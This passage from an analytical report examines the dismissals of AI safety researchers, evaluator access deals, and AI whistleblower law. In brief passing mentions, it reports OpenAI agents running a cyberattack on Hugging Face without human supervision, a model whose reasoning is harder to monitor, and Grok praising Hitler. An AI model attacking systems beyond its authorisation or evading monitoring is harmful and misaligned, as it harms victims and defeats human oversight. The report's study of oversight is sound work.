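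Meanwhile, on 1 September, the news site The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly makes its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood. Some of the messages to Greenblatt were set to disappear.

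The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. A week later the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied leaking to The Information or doing anything improper with METR. They also urged OpenAI to make sure people could still monitor its models, and to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators in the company. Each described, in a separate post, the reason OpenAI had given for the dismissal.

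| Person | Reason OpenAI gave, by that person's account | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and IT did not remove it when she asked |

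Korbak said he was told the reason only verbally, with no details of what he had said or when, before a security guard walked him out.

According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told NPR that all three employees had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company strongly agreed with their recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI has not published the specific violations.

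The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If Korbak sent METR something he had no permission to share, then OpenAI dismissed him both for how he communicated with METR and for mishandling information. His case depends on what he sent and what his instructions allowed. Wang does not deny having access to the inbox, so her case depends on whether she misused that access and on how OpenAI treats other people with leftover access.

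The leak inquiry partly supports OpenAI's account, because most companies would investigate an article that revealed a new model's design. But the three had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning visible, which was the subject of the article. Their campaign would have given an honest investigator reason to suspect them, but also a convenient excuse to any manager who wanted to get rid of them. The disappearing messages are similarly ambiguous. People use that setting for ordinary privacy as well as to hide leaks, and it also deletes evidence that could have cleared the three.

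### Responses from Congress and California

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They gave the company until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions, and it is unclear whether it did. Individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to reply. In an earlier letter about the Hugging Face attack, Casar had complained that OpenAI's response left important questions unanswered.

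The House Democrats also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If that is right, the two employees were able to speak but nobody acted on their warning, and protection from retaliation would not have fixed that.

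California's lawsuit could make more of OpenAI's internal records public, but a win would not decide why the three lost their jobs, because the state is suing under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not employment law. The three do not appear to have sued OpenAI or filed a complaint with a public agency. The state also quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees that rapid progress could lead to an irreversible loss of control. When prosecutors use staff warnings against a company in court, its lawyers have more reason to want such warnings kept private.

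### Whether the dismissals silenced colleagues

The three wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. They may know this from friends who still work there, but they gave no figures. Daniel Kokotajlo similarly told Fortune in 2024 of a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI trying to publish research on the risks of very capable AI. Both accounts come from people in conflict with the company. They have some value as evidence, but they don't show how many employees hold back.

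A survey could measure this better by asking safety staff whether they have avoided contacting an outside evaluator since October because they feared punishment, and whether they know of a reporting channel they would trust. Direct questions would probably understate the fear, as they did in the Bangladeshi garment factories, so the survey should add random noise to the answers. OpenAI has enough safety staff for this to work. If all of the roughly 200 in Olson's count answered, 20% had held back, and the software changed a random 20% of the "no" answers to "yes", the estimate would fall between about 14% and 26% in 95 surveys out of 100. An outside body would have to run the survey.

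### Beiermeister and Kim

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president for product policy, had a say in what its products should be allowed to do. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed her in January, after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. She called the accusation false, and OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

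Knowing whether the accusation was true would not fully settle this dispute. If OpenAI sincerely believed a false accusation, the dismissal was a mistake, not retaliation. But even a true accusation would not rule out retaliation, because OpenAI might have kept an executive who had done the same thing but supported adult mode.

Devin Kim, a former safety engineer at xAI, sued the company and its owner, SpaceX, for retaliation in June 2026. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers wrote, gives only his side. Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. He says he repeatedly warned that its chatbot, Grok, could help people make weapons and was biased against certain racial groups. In July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler on the social network X, he moved to the safety team full-time. The next month he sent the legal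 department a report on discrimination by the model.

On Friday 12 September 2025, Kim updated Elon Musk on the project and planned to present it to xAI's leaders the following week. On Monday, his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, told him the project was "not working out" and dismissed him. During the meeting, Kim phoned Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, who objected that the decision had no basis. According to Kim, Hendrycks argued with Ba again that evening and reported that Ba kept changing the reason. Kim then asked Musk for his job back but got no reply.

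The timing looks suspicious, but it is weaker evidence of retaliation for safety staff than for other employees. If an accountant reports fraud once in two years and the employer dismisses them on a random day in that period, there is about a 4% chance (30 days out of 730) that the dismissal falls within a month after the report. A safety engineer may raise a concern every month as part of the job, and any dismissal would then come within a month of one. The alleged changes in Ba's explanation are stronger evidence than the timing, because an employer with a genuine reason would usually stick to it. Hendrycks could confirm or deny the changes under oath.

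Ba might be a less willing witness for xAI than he once was. Tech Brew (2026) reported that he left in February 2026 with a friendly farewell, though Musk implied that he had pushed Ba out. Kim also says that most of the safety team left xAI after his dismissal. That fits Olson's count of two or three safety staff there, but Kim does not say why they left. Kim is asking the court for lost pay and damages, including punitive damages, but not specifically for his job back, so he could win without returning to safety work at xAI.

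### Aschenbrenner's dismissal and the 2024 exit agreements

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to *OpenAI #8*, in which thezvi summarises a podcast interview with Aschenbrenner, he had also refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign after it removed Altman in November 2023, and had written a memo criticising the company's security. thezvi stresses that the interview is one side of the story. In it, Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had told him the memo was the reason it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI later told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

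If Aschenbrenner's account is right, the company said outright that it would have treated the same breach more leniently without the memo. That would be unusually direct evidence of retaliation, but nobody has published a record of the conversation. As in the later cases, the alleged offence was close to ordinary research. Safety researchers often discuss drafts with people at other organisations. If a company bans sharing sensitive information but usually tolerates such discussions, it can later find a breach by almost anyone it wants to dismiss.

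The exit agreements that became public the following month banned criticism and put pressure on people who had already decided to leave. After the backlash, OpenAI released past employees from the agreements. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, credited the company for this but warned that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

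Hilton was one of the 13 people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. They asked AI companies for four commitments, which VentureBeat printed in full:

- to make no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by withholding shares or other money they have earned;
- to give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
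- to let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let an employee decide when the other channels had failed. OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). But the signatories wanted a way to reach someone outside the company, which a company hotline does not offer.

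Whistleblower Network News reported in July 2024 that anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The same month, five senators questioned OpenAI about its safety commitments, and Senator Schatz's office (2024) said the public needed to be able to trust the company's employment practices, among other things.

Two years later, criticism had become much more open. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI, or "pacing", a term Wang had coined. The letter does not show that it had become safer for one person to take a specific warning to an outside evaluator, because a company cannot easily fire hundreds of signatories and signing reveals no secrets.

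### Shares, secrets and rival employers

Employees of AI companies usually receive part of their pay in shares that become theirs over several years, or "vest". Employees who leave lose their unvested shares, which gives them a reason to stay and keep quiet until the next batch vests. Kim alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his shares from vesting. If so, the company would have profited from the dismissal at his expense. The 2024 exit agreements also put vested shares at risk, which employees should be able to keep when they leave.

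The table compares three choices for a hypothetical employee with $2 million in vested shares and $1 million in unvested ones. A rival would replace $800,000 of the unvested shares if the employee resigned, but would not hire someone dismissed over an alleged leak. Speaking out while employed carries a 50% risk of dismissal. An employee who speaks publicly after leaving cannot sign the exit agreement.

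| Choice | Expected loss under the 2024 terms | Expected loss without them |
|---|---|---|
| Speak out while employed | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Resign, then speak out | $2.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Resign and say nothing | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |

Under the 2024 terms, resigning and staying silent costs an employee far less than either resigning and speaking out or speaking out while employed. Without the terms, speaking out after resigning costs no more than staying silent. Resigning first still costs less than speaking out while employed, unless the risk of dismissal is below 20%. Withdrawing the agreements therefore did more to protect former employees' freedom to criticise than to help critics keep their jobs.

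Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 followed this pattern. Coxon left voluntarily, then publicly warned about where AI was heading and later publicly testified. The Hugging Face attack, at a rival company, was one reason for the resignation, according to NPR, and it attracted lawmakers' attention. Coxon's case shows that a researcher can reach a much wider audience by leaving. But a former employee cannot object at the next release meeting and no longer sees new test results, so their warnings become less informed as models change.

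Leaving is easier if other companies are hiring. In January 2026, staff left the start-up Thinking Machines for OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for very advanced AI, left in October 2024, citing limits on what he could publish as one reason. He does not seem to have left because of a threat. If safety staff can move this easily, a company can lose its critics without punishing any of them, as Hirschman's theory predicts.

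Confidentiality terms usually require former employees to keep trade secrets, even if they never promised not to criticise the company, and those secrets may include the details that would make a warning convincing. Companies have real reasons for such terms. In August 2025, xAI sued a former researcher, alleging that the researcher had stolen trade secrets to take to OpenAI. The researcher had quit three days after selling about $7 million in xAI shares, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Such sales also reduce an employer's leverage over honest critics, because a company cannot threaten to cancel shares that an employee has already sold.

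### Records that could settle the disputes

No one disputes that within about five weeks of METR's report, OpenAI had dismissed METR's technical contact and another employee who had worked on the investigation. Even if OpenAI had good reason, oversight lost people who knew the incident well. The disputed cases also show that a company can dismiss safety staff without telling the public exactly what they did wrong, or even telling the employee, by Korbak's account. These cases cannot show how common retaliation is.

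Wang's account may be the easiest to check. If she asked IT to remove her access to the executive's inbox, there should be a dated request, and server logs should show whether she opened any messages after that. For Korbak, the key records are his messages to METR and OpenAI's instructions about what METR could see. METR should have its own copies of the messages, but it declined to comment on the dismissals. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and someone could check this by comparing the original and edited versions. Any Signal messages that have disappeared may be impossible to recover, so the only evidence for that part of the dispute could be his and Greenblatt's accounts.

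Those records would show whether the three broke the rules, but not whether OpenAI would have dismissed them if they had never raised concerns. To determine that, an investigator would need to know how the company treated other employees who kept access they no longer needed or shared similar material with outsiders. The date when managers first discussed dismissing each of the three would also help. If that was before The Information's article appeared, the leak inquiry could not have been the original reason.

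The same approach would work for the other cases. For Kim, the most useful evidence is Ba's messages from before the Friday meeting with Musk, Kim's performance reviews and the date his next shares would have vested. For Beiermeister, it is the findings on the discrimination complaint and the penalties OpenAI imposed on other managers for similar findings. For Aschenbrenner, it is the document he shared and any notes from the meeting where he says OpenAI mentioned his memo.

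A court could order a company to hand over such records, and Kim's lawsuit might produce some of them unless the two sides settle first. Without a lawsuit, OpenAI and the three researchers could agree to let an independent investigator read the files and publish only the conclusions, which would protect trade secrets and the privacy of other staff. Balesni has publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns, but said he does not expect it to.

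## Case reports of pressure on AI evaluators, policy advocates and regulators

An AI company controls most of what an outside evaluator's staff need for their work, although it cannot dismiss them. Companies can also sue their critics or fund campaigns against legislators. Governments can remove officials or refuse them visas, and strangers have attacked people connected with AI.

### How a company can punish an evaluator

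A company can punish an evaluator for an unwelcome report by providing the next model too late to test it properly, or not at all. It can let the contract lapse and hire a competitor, or keep the contract but refuse to work with the person who wrote the report. It can also cut the most important evidence before publication. All of these can have innocent explanations, such as a rushed release or a security concern, so an outsider will struggle to recognise a punishment.

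Access to unreleased models is the most valuable thing a company can withhold from outside evaluators. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. A group that loses this access can still test a model after launch, when its results can no longer delay the release. The group cannot test models that the company uses only internally.

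Evaluators may soften a report even if nobody threatens them. Suppose an evaluator expects to do eight more assessments at a company, and one harsh sentence would raise the risk of losing them all by 25 percentage points. Keeping the sentence would then mean 0.25 × 8 = 2 fewer assessments on average. Even an evaluator who cares only about public safety might delete the sentence, and a company that seems easily offended would get gentler reports.

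METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR disclosed that its need for good working relationships influenced the pilot's design and some of its judgement calls, such as which redactions to challenge. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Careful authors often cut such claims, so the omissions would suggest bias only if METR would have kept a flattering claim with equally weak support. METR stands by its conclusions.

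The pilot also let any company withdraw silently before it had approved the use of its non-public information, so the public would not have known if a fifth company had joined and then left. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements.

### METR's access to Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work on these terms. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access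 to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's first big report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had no veto, and METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

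Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, since a report warning about rapid progress could speed it up by explaining how to achieve it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was punishing METR for its findings, which the company broadly agrees with. But readers cannot check METR's judgement, so they have to trust it.

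Members of Parliament cannot check it either. Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December, refusing to give the committee the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. At the Millstone nuclear plant, by contrast, the outside overseers reported to the regulator and the company at the same time.

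Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges also quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An auditor with such ties might have to withdraw. Anthropic announced the terms a month later, and the lack of a veto answers part of the criticism. But METR's right to enter still comes from an agreement with the company it assesses, while bank supervisors have theirs by law.

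### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of employee-level access on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what the company had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

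Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's terms on publication, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the size and aims of its project. The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms.

| Evaluator | Access | Company's control over the report | What the evaluator may reveal anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
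| METR at Anthropic | Six people, similar to employees | Can require redactions but has no veto | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether the findings depended on them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within agreed limits | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions and other limits affect its conclusions |
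| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Can request redactions of non-public information; bars results on internal-only models | Which access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within the access agreed for that run. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers and publish some findings as it goes. Mowshowitz thought this arrangement looked much like contract work.

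OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Such checks are reasonable for people who will see a company's secrets, but they could also let a company exclude someone whose last report it disliked, without ending its agreement with that person's employer. There is no sign that OpenAI has done this.

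Apollo also cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose employees tell Apollo five reassuring things and five worrying ones, none of which it can check for itself. If OpenAI confirms all the reassuring statements and two of the worrying ones, the report will contain five reassuring statements and two worrying ones. Apollo could add that OpenAI had declined to confirm three statements, but not what they were. If only a few people knew a fact, asking OpenAI to confirm it could also reveal which employee had talked.

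If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive the unredacted report, so someone with authority over safety will see any evidence withheld from the public, though the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment. OpenAI can request delays to publication. A delay of a few weeks may give engineers time to fix a dangerous flaw before attackers read about it, but it can also postpone bad news until after a release.

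A company can end a short pilot by letting it expire without a follow-up. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. If Transluce's first report is harsh, OpenAI could offer worse terms for that assessment or let the talks drag on. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, so OpenAI cannot threaten its fees, but it can withhold the broader access that Transluce wants.

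Apollo has already complained publicly that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The complaint shows that Apollo was willing to criticise its host during the pilot, but not that OpenAI was retaliating, since OpenAI could have had security reasons. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work, and it regards that right as an essential part of the agreement.

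Companies can also influence evaluators by offering rewards. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Individual evaluators may hope for a job at the company they assess. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo before joining OpenAI and that Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Such moves spread expertise, but they give evaluators a reason not to annoy a future employer. OpenAI's rules for the programme include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

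Evaluators also depend on their contacts inside the company, who can explain what a record means and where to find others. OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact in October. Whatever the reason, the dismissal could make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator. METR would then learn less even if its formal access stayed the same.

### The OpenAI subpoenas

Policy advocates can publish without a company's permission, but they can be vulnerable to legal action. Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, worked on SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It had also criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena from OpenAI on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.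 OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode itself.

Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, reports that on 10 October, after the governor had signed SB 53, Calvin accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. He said the company had demanded all his private communications about the bill. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, had also received a subpoena. In his view, it amounted to a demand for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

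OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Kwon said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and he wanted to know whether it was working with OpenAI's competitors. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode.

The brief gave OpenAI a reason to ask about Encode's links with Musk, but not obviously a reason to ask for everything Calvin had written about SB 53, a state bill. Those messages might have revealed the coordination with a competitor that OpenAI suspected, but a request for funding records and any contact with Musk or his companies would have tested much of that suspicion with far less intrusion. It would also help to know whether OpenAI sent equally broad demands to groups that had supported Musk's case but never criticised the company on safety.

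The subpoenas did not silence Encode, which refused to hand over any documents. OpenAI had not responded to the refusal by the time Calvin went public. He had waited to speak out until the governor signed the bill because he did not want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill's merits. He called this the most stressful period of his professional life. A subpoena can also slow a small organisation down. If answering one took all of one person's time for the last month of a bill's passage, a group of three would lose a third of its capacity when the work was most urgent.

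The demand for the Midas Project's contacts might harm other people more than it harms Johnston. An AI company employee thinking of speaking to a watchdog in confidence has to consider whether a court could later force the watchdog to reveal the conversation. The employee may stay silent even if the watchdog would have fought the subpoena and won.

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas. He wrote that he was speaking "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career" and that "this doesn't seem great". His comment shows that a fairly senior employee thought criticism might be risky, but it is not evidence that OpenAI punished him or would have done.

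### Election spending against legislators

In November 2025, Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes much AI regulation, chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress, had sponsored an AI safety bill called the RAISE Act. People dispute whether this was intimidation, but it was lawful. Voters are entitled to hear arguments against a candidate, and legislators have no right to keep their seats.

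Critics worry that these attacks will also deter legislators who see them. In Dal Bó and colleagues' theory, a threat works best when the group making it rarely has to carry it out. A $100 million fund could pay for $2 million attacks on 50 candidates, but it could influence many more legislators if they all believed that sponsoring an AI bill would make them the next target. Spending records would not show which of them had given way.

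The threat can also fail. New York's governor signed an amended version of the RAISE Act the month after the PAC named Bores as a target. A candidate can use such an attack to win attention and donations. Groups that favour AI safety laws spend money on elections too. Unless the advertisements themselves contain threats or harassment, anyone who calls one side's advertisements intimidation would have to say the same of the other's.

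Researchers could look for a chilling effect by comparing legislators in close seats, who have more to fear from a wealthy opponent, with those in safe seats. If legislators in close seats became less likely than the others to sponsor AI bills after November 2025, and this trend had not begun earlier, the spending would be a plausible cause. Even then, it would be hard to tell fear from persuasion, because a campaign against regulation may also change minds.

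### Pressure on AI regulators

The clearest known cases of pressure on AI agencies and similar bodies involve governments. In the United States, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that Chris Fall would be the new director of CAISI. The loss of its director in July and the planned move of senior officials to the White House could weaken the centre's independence, but the move could also give those officials more influence.

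In December 2025 the US State Department imposed visa restrictions on five Europeans, whom it accused of pressing American online platforms to censor Americans' views. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The other four worked for organisations that campaign against online hate or disinformation. One of them, Imran Ahmed, lived in the United States, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. European leaders condemned the restrictions.

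The dispute was about speech on platforms, not AI models, and none of the five worked for the EU's AI Office. But Breton had also been responsible for the AI Act as a commissioner. The restrictions came more than a year after he left that post, so leaving it did not protect him. A similar ban could hurt a technical specialist at the AI Office, because most of the companies the office supervises and many of the specialist's possible future employers are American. It is unclear whether the restrictions have made anyone at the office more cautious.

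These cases don't show how often strangers threaten staff at CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute or the AI Office. Such threats could be common without becoming widely known, since many American election officials who were threatened never told the police. An anonymous survey of staff at the three agencies could measure threats from the public, pressure from politicians and pressure from companies separately.

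### Violence around AI companies

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat from a man who had been linked to Stop AI, a protest group that says it is nonviolent. The company reportedly advised staff to take off their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with its logo. In April 2026 Altman's home in the city was attacked more than once, including with a petrol bomb. The same month, someone shot at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Staff at Anthropic have also received threats.

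Most of the known targets are executives or supporters of AI projects, not people whose job is to restrict AI. This fits the pattern in public health, where strangers mostly threatened leaders whose names they knew. The cases are therefore weak evidence about attempts to suppress oversight, because someone who attacks an AI company's chief executive probably does not want to weaken its safety tests.

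Violence by opponents of AI can still affect safety staff. They work in the same buildings as everyone else, and a person angry at an AI company may not care what a particular employee does there. Such violence could also make it harder to criticise a company from inside, if colleagues begin to treat public warnings as encouragement to attackers. It is unclear whether any safety researcher has resigned, softened a judgement or taken their name off a report for these reasons. A company could look for signs of this by checking whether staff became less willing to publish under their own names after April 2026.

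Security measures can also become a source of pressure. Critics have objected to Anthropic's monitoring of activists. A company facing threats has good reason to watch for people who might be dangerous, and reading public posts that mention its staff or offices is a modest way to do so. Keeping files on peaceful protesters would be harder to justify, especially if the files recorded whom they met. Some safety researchers know activists socially or share their concerns, and might avoid those activists if they thought their employer was watching.

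## AI whistleblower laws and company policies measured against the evidence

A researcher who reports a danger at an AI company may have strong legal protection, while someone at an outside evaluator who reports the same danger may have none. Each law forbids retaliation only for certain disclosures, defined by who reports, what they report and to whom. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and since August 2026 the EU has protected people who report breaches of its AI Act. A federal bill has been pending in Congress since May 2025.

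Suppose an AI company in San Francisco finds that its new model gives expert help with making a biological weapon. Under the company's published safety plan, this result should delay the release. Managers leave the result out of the public report and release the model anyway. Three people find out, and each reports it: a safety researcher at the company, a freelance contractor whom an outside evaluator hired to help test the model, and a tester at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

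### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI. Others have probably crossed the computing threshold since.

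One of the two ways employees can qualify for protection under the law is to report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. Only "covered employees" can do this, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible. LawAI expects the definition to include most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could limit it to a few members of the safety team or extend it to everyone who works on information security.

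*Labor Code section 1107*, as reproduced by Public.Law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

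The threshold is based on the size of the possible harm, with no minimum probability. A model almost certain to cause 40 deaths would fall below it, while one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 100,000 deaths might exceed it if a court considered that chance "material". The single-incident rule also excludes a model that put hundreds of people at risk in separate accidents.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face without human supervision, which is the kind of conduct the law covers. But to be protected, an employee who had warned about the attack beforehand would have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Few break-ins at a single company do that much harm. The employee might have argued that agents able to break into one company could do far worse elsewhere.

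The other way to qualify for protection is to report a violation of the law, and California's general whistleblower law protects every employee who does. SB 53 expanded what employees can report by setting new rules for AI developers. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

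The researcher in the example is in a strong position because the managers hid the result. Ignoring the plan and misleading the public are both likely violations, so the researcher doesn't have to prove anything about 50 deaths. If the plan had allowed the release and the company had published the result, the company might have broken no rule. Then only a covered employee could have claimed protection, and only for a danger above the threshold.

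A covered employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that it includes members of Congress. The law does not explicitly protect reports to journalists. LawAI also criticises the lack of confidentiality rules for reports outside the company, although the Attorney General must keep the identity of callers to the state's whistleblower hotline confidential during the initial review, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A bigger weakness may be that the Attorney General has no clear power to act on a danger if the company has broken no law.

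An employee who sues has to show that their report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. This heavy burden suits cases like the OpenAI dismissals, where the company holds most of the records.

The law, as published by FindLaw, also lets a court issue a temporary order before the case is over if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated. The order could, for example, keep the employee in the job. The court has to consider the chilling effect on other employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The company can still dismiss the person for unrelated conduct. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of a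 deadline for claims. California's general rules probably apply, giving employees one year to complain to the state Labor Commissioner and three years to sue.

SB 53 does not protect the contractor. California's whistleblower laws cover employees. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company for a long period might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but the contractor in the example does not work for the AI company. The CAISI tester is a federal employee and has to rely on federal law.

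### The EU's whistleblower rules

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. The AI Act extended it to breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026. The Directive covers employees, freelancers, the staff of contractors and suppliers, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff. It also covers relatives and colleagues whom a company might punish instead, and organisations that the reporting person works for. LawAI points out that family protection matters in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI and one could lose a job over the other's report.

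The Directive protects reports of breaches, but not reports of dangers that involve no breach. In practice the difference is often small, because the AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Hiding the fact that a model failed a safety test on biological weapons would probably breach those duties. It is less clear whether the Directive would protect someone who reported a danger that nobody had yet thought to test for.

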